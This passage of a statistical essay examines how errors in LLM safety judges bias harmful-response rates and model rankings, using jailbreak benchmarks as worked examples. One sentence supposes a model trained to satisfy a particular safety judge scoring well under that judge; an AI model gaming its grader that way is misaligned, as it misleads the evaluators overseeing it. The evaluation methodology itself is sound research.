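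On the calibration set, the judge flags 47.5% of responses and people mark 50% as harmful, so PPI adds 2.5 points to the test set's flagged rate of 22%, when it should subtract 2. Conditional calibration multiplies the flagged share by the judge's precision on the calibration set, then adds the harmful responses it expects among the unflagged ones. That precision is 95%, but it falls to 82% on the test set, so the method overestimates how many flagged responses are harmful.

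Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They held the test's true rate at 50% and varied the calibration set's rate between 25% and 75%. Of the methods they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased. PPI therefore needs a fresh random sample from each test.

### When the responses are harder or easier to grade

Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias, which David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described in 1978. The "spectrum" is the range of people tested, from severely to mildly ill, and from perfectly healthy to free of the disease but with similar symptoms. A test tried on very sick patients and fit volunteers will look better than it does in an ordinary clinic, because its sensitivity depends on the mix of sick people tested and its specificity on the mix of people without the disease.

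A judge's false-positive rate can change in the same way. A judge might wrongly flag 2% of plain refusals, but 50% of harmless responses that discuss a dangerous subject without giving usable help. If three quarters of the harmless responses in the calibration set are of the second kind, the judge's false-positive rate there is 38%. If only a fifth of the harmless test responses are, its false-positive rate on the test is under 12%. Rogan–Gladen with the calibration rate would then subtract far too many false alarms from the test result, even though the judge and its instructions haven't changed.

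In practice, the true rate and the difficulty of the cases often change together. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models a disease as a continuous scale with a fixed cut-off. When the disease becomes rarer, a larger share of sick patients are just above the cut-off and a larger share of healthy patients are well below it. Sensitivity therefore falls and specificity rises, and in the paper's example they vary by 30%. A safer AI model could plausibly have the same effect on a judge, because its few failures may be milder and its refusals plainer. If so, the judge's error rates on a less safe model are a poor guide to its error rates on a safer one.

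*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that AI judges validated on one model's outputs do worse on other models' outputs. The ScopeBench judge had a specificity of 65.4% in one audit and 90.5% in another, although different people labelled the two audits, which may explain part of the gap. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates measured on one agent can't in general be applied to another. It recommends correcting a result for judge error only where the calibration set covers the kind of responses in the test, and reporting a range otherwise. This procedure has not yet been tested on real agents with live judges.

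If evaluators know what makes responses hard to grade, they can measure the grader's error rates separately for each kind of response. Lee and colleagues suggest, for example, correcting the results for short and long responses separately and then combining them. In the invented case above, measuring separate error rates for refusals and for everything else would solve the problem. But each group needs its own calibration labels, and the method can't correct for a difference that nobody recorded.

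### An impossible correction

MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, has published results that its own error rates contradict. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, both as written and in versions rewritten with known jailbreak techniques such as role-play or encoded text. A group of AI judges flagged 11.08% of responses to the plain requests as unsafe, and 18.65% of responses to the rewritten ones.

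The team compared the judges' verdicts with human labels on 859 responses. The judges missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones, which gives a sensitivity of 0.836, a specificity of 0.621 and a J of 0.457.

With a false-positive rate of 37.9%, the judges should flag about 37.9% of responses even from a model that never misbehaves. The plain requests produced 2,112 responses, so if every one had been safe, the judges should have flagged about 800. They flagged 234. For the rewritten requests, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives

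(0.1865 + 0.621 − 1) / 0.457 = −0.42

or a true rate of −42%. For the plain requests it gives −59%.

Chance can produce a slightly negative result, but these are too far below zero for that. The paper doesn't report how many of the 859 responses were safe. If only 100 were, a 95% interval for the false-positive rate would still run from roughly 28% to 47%. The real uncertainty is greater because the responses came from just 15 requests, but a gap of 19 points is still hard to attribute to chance.

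Any grader that does better than guessing flags a share of responses between its false-positive rate and its sensitivity. So the judges' false-positive rate on the benchmark was at most about 19% for the rewritten requests and 11% for the plain ones. The published error rates can't be right for the benchmark's responses.

### Why the error rates don't fit

The 859 responses came from jailbreak attempts, and Maple and colleagues say such responses are harder to grade than responses to plain requests. This difference in difficulty may explain the mismatch for the plain requests, but not the one for the rewritten requests.

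A difference in the mix of responses is a more likely cause. The labelled set came from 12 models and 15 requests, while the benchmark used eight models and 264 requests. Maple and colleagues report that the human labels seemed to vary more with the model that wrote the response than with the person labelling it. The judges first check whether a response is a refusal, so plain refusals should be easy to grade. If the models in the labelled set gave more half-answers and the benchmark models gave more outright refusals, the false-positive rate would drop, as in the invented example. The team also used the labelled set to refine the attacks, so the set may include responses to attack versions that the final benchmark dropped.

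Some other possible explanations don't account for the gap. The labelled set lacks two attacks that the team added later, but those are only two of the eleven in the benchmark's results, too few to account for such a large gap. Even the most effective category of attack, role-play and templates, had an average unsafe rate of 35.7%, which is below the supposed minimum. The team also chose its judges using the same 859 labels, but that would tend to make the measured error rates too low.

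Mistakes in the human labels could be part of the answer. If the annotator marked some unsafe responses as safe, the judges' correct flags on them would count as false alarms. The published data can't separate this from a difference in the responses.

### Do the relative grades still hold?

Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe rates as precise estimates but argue that the judges were stable enough for relative grading. They divide each model's flagged rate by that of a fixed reference model, which is meant to partly cancel errors common to all models. A ratio of 0.5 or less is graded "Very Good", and a ratio of 3 or more is graded "Poor".

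Missed harms cancel in a ratio if the judges miss the same share for every model and raise no false alarms. False alarms add a similar amount to both rates, which pulls the ratio towards 1. Suppose the reference model truly fails 2% of the time and another model fails 8%. The second model's rate is four times as high, so it should be graded "Poor". But the example judge would flag 6.7% and 11.8%, a ratio of less than 1.8, so the model would be graded "Fair".

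If the published error rates were right, the scale would barely work. Every model's expected flagged rate would lie between 37.9% and 83.6%, so no model could be expected to reach three times the reference or to earn the top grade, "Excellent", which requires a flagged rate of 0.1% or less. The judges' error rates on the benchmark must have been lower than the published ones, but nobody has measured how much lower.

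The argument also depends on the errors being similar across models, and Maple and colleagues concede that they may not be. The impossible correction suggests that the judges' false-positive rate differed by a factor of two or more between two sets of jailbreak responses, even though the sets shared most of their attacks. The rate could easily differ between two models as well. The grades may still be roughly right, but the 859 labels don't establish that. Labels on a random sample of the benchmark's own responses, with enough from each model, would show whether they are.

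### Labelling only the flagged responses

Auditors often save effort by checking only the responses the judge flagged. Medicine has the same problem, called partial verification. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a threshold, so they learn little about how many men below it have cancer.

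In the earlier example, the judge graded 1,000 responses, 200 of them harmful, and flagged 220. An auditor who labels only the flagged responses finds 180 harmful and 40 harmless, so the judge's precision is 82% and at least 18% of all the responses are harmful. But the audit misses the 20 harmful responses that the judge didn't flag. Error rates calculated from these labels alone would show a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, because every response in the audit was flagged.

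Labeling a few unflagged responses doesn't fix this by itself. If the auditor labels a random tenth of the 780 unflagged responses, they would expect to find 2 harmful and 76 harmless. Pooling all the labels gives a sensitivity of 99%, which is too high, and a specificity of 66%, which is too low. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same pattern in medical studies.

The solution is to weight the labels. Each unflagged response in the audit represents ten, so the 2 missed harms and 76 harmless responses count as 20 and 760, which gives the correct sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.95. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes developed a correction of this kind for medical tests in 1983. The correction is unreliable when the audit finds few missed harms. In this example, the audit has about a one-in-eight chance of finding none, which would put estimated sensitivity at 100%.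 It has a similar chance of finding four or more, which would put the estimate at 82% or lower.

An audit can therefore focus on the most suspicious responses as long as it samples every group at random and at a known rate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice exam, grouping them by how confident the model said it was. With 200 labels, the estimate of the model's accuracy was typically off by 4.6 points when each group got the same number of labels, and by 2.5 points when larger groups got more. The model's stated confidence didn't have to be accurate, because the method used it only to form the groups.

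Another shortcut is to have an expert check the flagged responses and a cheaper grader check the rest. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns that if the two checks give different results, the measured error rates can be biased in either direction.

### Agreement statistics depend on the true rate

Human labels contain mistakes too, and researchers usually look for them by measuring how often two people agree. The common statistic is Cohen's kappa:

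kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would match if each gave out labels at random at their usual rates. When nearly all responses are harmless, two graders who say "harmless" almost every time will match almost every time, so chance agreement is high and kappa can be low. *AdversaBench* (2026) notes that tests of jailbreak attacks are especially prone to this. It affects comparisons between a judge and the correct labels as well. For the example judge:

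| True rate | Agreement | Kappa | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 94.0% | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 94.8% | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| 1% | 95.0% | 0.25 | 0.85 |

The judge is equally good in every row, but kappa falls from 0.85 to 0.25 while agreement rises slightly. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends J for judging the judges, because it doesn't depend on the true rate. (That holds only while sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, so J offers no protection against spectrum bias.)

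Some safety researchers use kappa because they believe it solves this problem. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tests how chatbots respond to users with symptoms of psychosis. It uses kappa on the grounds that most labels were likely to be negative and that kappa is robust to that imbalance. Its judges' kappas on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. Some of that spread could come from how common each problem was rather than how well the judges recognised it.

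### When the human labels are wrong

In the MLCommons study, nine people labelled the same 40 responses, and their agreement score on the final verdict was 0.88. A single person labelled the other 819 responses. That score suggests that the labelling rules were fairly clear, but it doesn't show how often that person was wrong on them. Two people can also agree because they make the same mistake.

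Errors in the reference labels can make a good judge look bad. Suppose the judge is perfect, but the human annotator misses 10% of harmful responses and marks 5% of harmless ones as harmful. If 20% of responses are truly harmful, the judge's apparent sensitivity is 82%. If 5% are, it falls to 49%, because more than half of the responses the annotator marks as harmful are actually harmless. Correcting for the judge's apparent errors makes the result worse. In the 20% case, the Rogan–Gladen correction would change the judge's flagged rate from the correct 20% to the annotator's 22%.

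Choi and colleagues show how to correct for human error when its size is known. They first apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to the human labels. Suppose the annotator has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98, and marks 20.6% of responses as harmful. The true rate is (0.206 − 0.02) / 0.93, or 20%.

The second step finds the judge's error rates. Let x be the share of all responses that are harmful and flagged by the judge, and y the share that are harmless and flagged. Then

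share that both mark as harmful = 0.95x + 0.02y

share that only the judge marks as harmful = 0.05x + 0.98y

Both shares on the left come directly from the data and are 17.18% and 4.82% for the example judge. Solving the equations gives x = 18% and y = 4%. Dividing x by the 20% of responses that are harmful gives a sensitivity of 0.90, and dividing y by the 80% that are harmless gives a false-positive rate of 0.05. Without the correction, the sensitivity would have appeared to be 0.83 and the false-positive rate 0.06.

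This calculation assumes conditional independence, which means that among responses with the same true label, the judge is equally likely to err whether or not the human did. That often won't hold, because both can misjudge an ambiguous or well-disguised response. In the extreme case, the judge mislabels every response that the human mislabels. The uncorrected sensitivity is then 0.95, which is too high, and the correction raises it to 1.03, which is impossible. The correction also lowers the false-positive rate from 0.03 to under 0.02, further from the true 0.05.

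The correction also needs the human annotators' error rates, which have to come from a smaller set of labels that several experts have agreed on. Choi and colleagues conclude that if the annotator's reliability is unknown and each response has only one label, the data generally can't determine the true rate.

### Questions with no one right label

Sometimes people disagree because the question has more than one reasonable answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that most studies make annotators choose a single label even when they find two acceptable. A person and a judge may then choose differently without either being wrong. If a fifth of responses are borderline, and people label half of these harmful while the judge labels all of them harmful, they will disagree on 10% of all responses for this reason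 alone.

Guerdan and colleagues used five commercial models to judge whether online comments were toxic. The judge that ranked best under standard validation performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. They recommend asking annotators to select every label they consider reasonable. An evaluator still has to decide what share of people must find a response harmful before it counts as harmful, and the true rate of harmful responses depends on that decision. Since collecting more labels can't settle where to set the threshold, reporting the rate under both a strict and a lenient one is a useful check.

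### Estimating error rates without reference labels

Some methods try to avoid human labels altogether by using the pattern of agreement among several judges. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a procedure that works roughly like this:

1. Guess each response's label by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate the true rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity.
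3. Use those figures to recalculate how likely each response is to be harmful, giving more weight to the better judges.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Three judges can produce eight patterns of verdicts. The shares of these patterns add up to 100%, so the data supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, namely three sensitivities, three specificities and the true rate. If the judges are better than chance and their mistakes are independent, the data are just enough to find all seven.

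Two judges supply only three numbers for five unknowns. Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed in 1980 that a second group of responses can make up the difference. Two groups supply six numbers, and if the judges' error rates are the same in both, there are six unknowns. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* sets out the three assumptions. The groups must have different true rates, the tests must have the same error rates in both groups, and the tests' mistakes must be conditionally independent. In either group,

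share that both judges flag = Se₁ × Se₂ × T + (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − T)

where T is the group's true rate. Multiplying the two judges' rates together is valid only if their mistakes are independent.

The method's assumptions fit safety tests badly. Plain and jailbreak requests would make two convenient groups with different true rates, but their error rates probably differ too, because Maple and colleagues found jailbreak responses harder to grade. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) used the method with two automatic classifiers to estimate true rates for two groups in a breast cancer dataset. The estimate was 82% for one group, where the true rate was 64%, and 3.5% for the other, where it was 12%.

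### Why shared mistakes break these methods

Dawid–Skene treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. If three judges all have the example judge's error rates and make exactly the same mistakes, they never disagree, so the method estimates their error rates as zero. On a test with a true rate of 1%, its estimate would be 5.85%.

Real judges share many of their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared the results with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. The number of independent judges that would provide the same information is

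judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation)

which is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items. When they were unanimous they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Dawid–Skene and similar methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

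Judges from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses where people had already chosen the better one. The judges' errors correlated at 0.56 on average on a general dataset and 0.60 on a safety dataset. By the same formula, the three judges provided as much information as about 1.4 independent ones. Strong models shared fewer mistakes with weak ones, so mixing the two gave more independent information. Neither study asked judges to label individual responses as harmful, so the exact correlations may not carry over, but they are a reason not to assume by default that judges' errors are independent.

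Asking one judge the same question several times is another way to estimate its error rates. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) notes that three or more verdicts per response are enough if the verdicts are independent, and develops a model for correlated verdicts. But if the judge misreads a response the same way every time, the repeated verdicts contain no sign of the mistake.

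Medical statisticians have also built models that allow for shared mistakes. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that these models require the analyst to know which tests are related, and that they add unknowns when the data may not hold enough information to estimate them. However, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found in simulations that wrongly assuming tests err independently biased the estimates much less than treating one imperfect test as the truth.

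### What remains without independence

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that if there is no limit on how judges may share mistakes, any pattern of agreement among them is compatible with every true rate of harmful responses from 0% to 100%. This is because the judges might all be responding to something unrelated to harm. Assuming that harmful responses get at least as many flags as harmless ones doesn't narrow the range.

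Human labels can narrow it, even if they only show that the judge meets some minimum standard. If sensitivity is at least a and specificity is at least b, then

(flagged rate + b − 1) / b ≤ true rate ≤ flagged rate / a

with anything below 0% or above 100% cut off. If an audit shows that the example judge's sensitivity is at least 0.85 and its specificity at least 0.93, a flagged rate of 22% means that the true rate is between 16% and 26%. This is less precise than a corrected estimate, but it stays valid if the judge does better on the test than it did in the audit.

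If the judges' error rates were no higher on the MLCommons benchmark than on the labelled set, the true rate of unsafe responses is between 0% and 13% for the plain requests and between 0% and 22% for the rewritten ones. This assumption no longer contradicts the flagged rates, because it allows for fewer false alarms on the benchmark than on the labelled set. The upper limits still assume that the judges caught at least 83.6% of unsafe responses. If the benchmark's unsafe responses were milder than those in the labelled set, the judges may have caught fewer, and the true rates could exceed these limits.

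## When does a ranking of models survive grading error?

A ranking can be correct even when every rate in it is wrong. Suppose a grader has the same sensitivity and the same specificity on every model's responses, and a J above zero. Then, on average, a model with a higher true rate also gets a higher flagged rate. Any two models are then on the same line from true rate to flagged rate, with slope J, so subtracting one flagged rate from the other gives

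flagged gap = J × true gap

False alarms add the same starting amount to both flagged rates, so they cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other. J is positive, so the flagged gap has the same sign as the true gap. This holds for every pair of models, so the ranking does not change.

An evaluator doesn't need a calibration set to use this result, because the size of the two error rates doesn't matter. Even a judge with a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.70 would rank models correctly, given enough responses. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a test in which a share K of the scores is noise that affects every model equally. It shows that the true gap between two models is then the observed gap divided by 1 − K, so their order doesn't change.

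The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't improve a ranking when it uses the same error rates for every model. It divides both the gap between two models and the sampling error of that gap by J, so it can't separate models that the raw rates couldn't.

All of this depends on the errors being equal across models. If they differ by model, the order can reverse.

### Gaps shrink and ratios collapse

The example judge shrinks a gap of 10 points to 8.5, and a smaller gap takes more responses to detect. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so it grows by a factor of about 1/J², or 1.4 for this judge.

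That rule works when both rates are well away from zero. When harm is rare, most flags are false alarms, and their random variation makes a difference between models even harder to detect. The last two columns below give the approximate number of responses per model needed for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the 5% level.

| True rates | Flagged rates | True ratio | Flagged ratio | Needed with a perfect grader | Needed with the example judge |
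|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 22% and 30.5% | 1.5 | 1.39 | 290 | 420 |
| 1% and 10% | 5.85% and 13.5% | 10 | 2.3 | 100 | 230 |
| 0.1% and 1% | 5.09% and 5.85% | 10 | 1.15 | 1,100 | 14,000 |

In the last row, Model A is ten times safer than the other model, but the judge's flagged rates make it look only slightly safer. A large enough test will still show that Model A is safer, but nobody could learn from these rates that it is ten times safer.

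False alarms cause nearly all of this distortion. The flagged ratio in the last row would reach even 9 only if the judge's false-positive rate were below about 0.011%, or roughly one false alarm per 9,000 harmless responses.

Correcting the two rates recovers the ratio of 10 in principle, but only if the evaluator knows the false-positive rate almost exactly. If the true rate is 5%, an estimate of 4.95% gives a corrected ratio of about 7, and an estimate of 5.05% gives about 23. Measuring a false-positive rate to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 730,000 human labels on harmless responses, so in practice the ratio can't be recovered.

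A developer should therefore be more careful with claims of "times safer" than with claims of "points safer". An evaluator needs only J to correct a gap in points, and a 5% error in J causes about a 5% error in the corrected gap.

The shrinking also helps in checking a suspicious result. If a grader mislabels harmful and harmless responses at the same rate ε, then J is 1 − 2ε. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) derives this factor for a gap between two scores of the same model and notes that random label swaps can only shrink such a gap. Random noise in the labels therefore can't explain away a large gap, but errors that depend on the thing being compared could enlarge it. The paper concedes that possibility, and its own human check covered only 20 items.

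### Chance can still put close models in the wrong order

The result about order concerns averages, but any real test has a limited number of responses. If two models have true rates of 20% and 22% and each gives 1,000 responses, even a perfect grader would put them in the wrong order about 14% of the time by chance. With the example judge, this rises to about 18%, so most of the risk comes from sampling rather than grading errors.

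With 10,000 responses per model, the example judge ranks this pair in the wrong order in only about 1 in 500 tests. A larger test therefore makes a ranking more reliable, but it doesn't reduce the bias in an overall rate.

Grading errors are again much more likely to change the ranking when rates are low. With 1,000 responses from each model, a perfect grader would almost never misorder the models with true rates of 0.1% and 1%, but the example judge would do so more than one time in five.

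Evaluators can reduce the sampling error without adding questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates two kinds of noise, one from the choice of questions and one from variation in a model's answers to the same question. Giving both models the same questions removes much of the first kind, because a hard question is usually hard for both. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the second kind, which the paper finds is typically larger. In its example, the smallest detectable difference between two models is 8 points when they get the same questions, and between 2 and 4 points when their answers are also averaged.

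Neither method changes J. If the judge misreads a certain type of refusal, it will keep misreading it no matter how many times each model answers.

### Wrong answer keys do less harm to a comparison

When the answer key wrongly treats some harmless requests as harmful, every model faces the same faulty prompts, so the errors partly cancel.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 supposedly harmful prompts are harmless, and model A answers 48 of them while model B answers 45. Counting those answers as harmful raises both models' measured rates of harmful answers by almost 5 points but changes the gap between them by only 0.3 points. If a judge instead wrongly flagged a similar number of answers at random, separately for each model, chance would typically move the gap by about a point.

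*BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) asks models how a program's running time and memory use grow with the size of its input. Software generates the answer key, which agrees with human labels on 84% of the time questions and 82% of the memory questions, so roughly one answer in six may be wrong. An appendix reports that treating the label errors as independent between models overstates the spread of the gap between two models' scores by a factor of 1.8 to 3.0.

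That factor can be turned into a correlation. If the faulty labels add the same amount of spread to each model's score, then

overstatement = 1 / √(1 − r)

where r is the correlation between the errors in the two scores. Factors of 1.8 and 3.0 correspond to correlations of about 0.69 and 0.89. An evaluator who ignored this would put margins of error around the gap that are far too wide, and might dismiss a real difference.

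This cancellation depends on the models behaving similarly on the faulty prompts. If model A refuses all 50 harmless requests and model B answers them all, the key makes A look 5 points safer than it should.

Grading error is one reason to be suspicious of very small gaps between models. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) finds 99.91% agreement between its source's answer keys from one year to another. It treats the remaining 0.1% or so as a noise floor and warns against interpreting smaller differences between models. Safety test sets are probably much less consistent, given the faulty prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues found.

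### What happened when researchers fixed the labels

Researchers have studied this question for years in standard machine learning tests. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. The figure was 6% for the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

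Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels didn't change the ranking of models on the full ImageNet test or on CIFAR-10, a smaller image test. To make the rankings change, they removed images that had been labelled correctly from the start, one at a time, which increased the share of images with corrected labels. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 once that share had risen by 6 percentage points.

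The larger models fell behind because they had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes from training data that contained the same kinds of error, and repeating those mistakes had raised their scores under the old labels. This exception could matter for safety evaluations, because a model trained to satisfy a particular safety judge could gain a similar advantage when the same judge tests it.

Chambon and colleagues describe another case, from the programming test HumanEval. Other researchers added many more checks to catch faulty programs that the original test had passed. The reported success rates fell by as much as 19% to 29%, depending on the measure, but the order of the models barely changed, and the few that switched places had been almost tied.

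### Ranking without any reference labels

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, work out exactly when judges' scores are enough to recover the true ranking without human labels. They assume unlimited responses, which removes sampling error and leaves the judges' unknown error rates as the only source of uncertainty.

A single judge that gives yes-or-no labels is enough to rank models if it does better than chance and has the same error rates on every model. Each model's flagged rate then falls between the judge's false-positive rate and its sensitivity, and a higher flagged rate means a higher true rate. The ranking therefore doesn't require knowing the judge's false-positive rate or sensitivity.

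When the same AI models are both judges and competitors, a common worry is that judges may treat their own responses differently. The full ranking can still be recovered if each judge is consistent on all the other models, but this requires at least two judges and four models.

An example shows how. Suppose models P and Q are also the judges, and R and S are two other models. P can't be trusted to judge P, and Q can't be trusted to judge Q. But both can judge R and S, which can serve as fixed marks on a scale:

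| Judge | Flags R | Flags S | Flags the other judge | Position between R and S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 20% | Q: 16% | 60% of the way |
| Q | 8% | 24% | P: 14% | 37.5% of the way |

The two judges have different error rates, so their percentages can't be compared directly. But each judge's flagged rate is a straight-line function of the true rate, which preserves relative positions. Q's true rate is therefore 60% of the way from R's to S's, and P's is 37.5% of the way, so P is safer than Q.

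### Why scores with three or more levels are different

Many judges give a score instead of a yes or no. Vossler and colleagues prove that the ranking of models can't always be recovered from such scores, however many judges there are, even if each judge has the same error rates on every model.

Suppose a judge gives 0 to a safe response, 1 to a partly harmful one and 2 to a fully harmful one, and the evaluator ranks models by their average score. These are the judge's labels for two models, followed by the true averages under two possible explanations:

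| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled safe | 80% | 72% |
| Labelled partly harmful | 4% | 24% |
| Labelled fully harmful | 16% | 4% |
| True average if the judge is perfect | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| True average if it calls half of partly harmful responses safe | 0.40 | 0.56 |

A is worse if the judge is perfect, but B is worse if the judge misses half of the partly harmful responses, because B has many more of them. Both explanations fit the judge's labels exactly, and in both the judge has the same error rates on the two models. Only human labels, or some other knowledge about the judge, could show which is right.

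Merging the scores into "harmful" and "safe" doesn't fully solve the problem, because a judge with the same error rates on every model at three levels can have different error rates at two. The second judge in this example would have a sensitivity of 0.83 on A, whose harmful responses are mostly severe, but only 0.54 on B, whose harmful responses are mostly mild. The ranking is still correct in this example, but the proof no longer guarantees it. Evaluators who want to use the yes-or-no result should check that the judge catches mild and severe harms at similar rates, or that the models produce them in similar proportions.

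### How well the theory fits real judges

Vossler and colleagues tested these ideas on five benchmarks, none of them about safety. For three, they ranked 19 models using two fairly weak judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, chosen because they would make mistakes. The other two benchmarks already had human ratings.

The researchers built a statistical model with a setting for how much a judge's behaviour can vary between candidates. When they increased this setting, the estimated ranking hardly changed on three benchmarks, with a correlation above 0.95 between the old and new rankings. On the other two, MMLU-Pro and the mathematics test Omni-MATH, the correlation fell to 0.77 and 0.86. The Omni-MATH scores were close together, so a small change in the assumed errors reordered the candidates.

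When they ranked the models by the average of the two judges' scores, the ranking correlated well with the true one (0.92 on the science test GPQA and 0.88 on MMLU-Pro). But the usual 95% intervals, which allow only for sampling error, contained a model's true rank just 56% of the time on GPQA and 47% on MMLU-Pro. Intervals that also allowed for unknown judge errors contained it 89% and 100% of the time.

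GPQA and MMLU-Pro both have right-or-wrong answers, so intervals based on sampling error alone should have been roughly accurate if the judges had treated every model equally. The intervals were inaccurate, which suggests that the judges didn't. The judges still got the general order right, but the exact ranks were much less certain than these intervals indicated.

### Simulated errors in a safety test

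In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote jailbreak prompts for ten countries, each in a local language and about local harms, such as fraud involving South Korean housing deposits. They tested ten leading models on all ten countries and 27 national models on their own countries. The judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with human annotators on 82.9% of 700 sampled jailbreak responses.

To see whether the judge's mistakes could change their findings, they ran 1,000 simulations in which they randomly flipped labels at the observed disagreement rates. They also tried higher error rates. The average rank correlation with the original results was between 0.933 and 0.975, depending on the setting. (A correlation of 1 means an identical order. In a list of ten, swapping one pair of neighbours gives 0.988.)

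Flipping labels that already contain errors distorts an overall rate but does less harm to a ranking. If the flips are equally likely for every model, they multiply the gaps between models by J again but don't change the expected order. A 10-point gap that the example judge has already reduced to 8.5 would fall to 7.2. The simulation is therefore, if anything, a harsh test of random error, and the ranking survived it.

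But this also means the simulation could hardly have changed the overall ranking of the ten leading models. They all answered the same prompts, and their attack success rates ranged from 2.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 98.8% for Mistral Large 3. Randomly flipping grades can only reorder models with similar rates, such as GPT-5.4 at 47.1% and Gemini 3 Flash at 50.0%. It doesn't test what would happen if GPT-5.2 graded one model's style of answer more leniently. Choi, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their results support robustness to random errors but don't rule out systematic bias.

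In the comparison of three judges on 500 jailbreak responses, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5 had a kappa of 0.84 with each other, but only 0.59 and 0.69 with the human labels. Because they agree with each other more than with people, they probably make some of the same mistakes. A ranking could therefore stay the same under a different judge and still be wrong.

### Correcting the judge by hand

A better test is to have people correct the judge's mistakes and then rank the models again. *KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this on a small scale for image generators. Its benchmark tests whether a picture gets facts right, such as how a lens bends light, rather than safety. The judge's pass-or-fail verdict matched the human one on 88% of 480 images.

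In an audit of 50 images from five models, correcting the judge's errors left the top model first but swapped the second and third, so one of the ten pairs of models changed order. Unlike the simulation, this audit could have revealed errors that favoured one model. But with about ten images per model, a single image moves a score by about 10 points, so the audit could have revealed only a very large bias, and the one swap could easily be chance.

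Yu and colleagues also ranked ten models again with each of two other judges, and no model moved by more than two places. Each new judge put about 4 of the 45 pairs of models in a different order, about as many as a second run of the original judge with the same settings did.

### How much of the uncertainty comes from the judge?

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) separates the judge's random variation from ordinary sampling error. Four judges each compared ten models' answers with those of a fixed baseline model, repeating the comparisons ten times with identical inputs. The judges ran at temperature zero, a setting meant to make a model's output repeatable, but their verdicts still varied. Between any two runs, the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave different verdicts on about 5% of comparisons.

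Small random changes in grading hardly affected the ranking, because hundreds of them mostly averaged out. On both Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the same model came first in all ten runs, and the same models made up the top three and the top five.

Ayyagari then asked which neighbouring models the test could reliably tell apart. The method repeatedly drew a new random set of prompts from the originals, picked one of the judge's runs for each prompt, and ranked the models again. If two neighbours kept their order in fewer than 95% of these trials, Ayyagari counted them as unresolved. A list of ten models has nine neighbouring pairs, and these are the numbers of unresolved pairs on Arena-Hard:

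| Judge | Only the prompts vary | Only the judge's runs vary | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

The judges' randomness alone could leave three or four pairs of neighbouring models unresolved, but the limited number of prompts had already left most of those pairs unresolved. On AlpacaEval 2, four of nine pairs were unresolved with Gemini as the judge, and again its randomness added none to that count. A perfectly repeatable judge would also leave most of these pairs unresolved, so money for a clearer ranking should usually go to more prompts before more runs of the judge.

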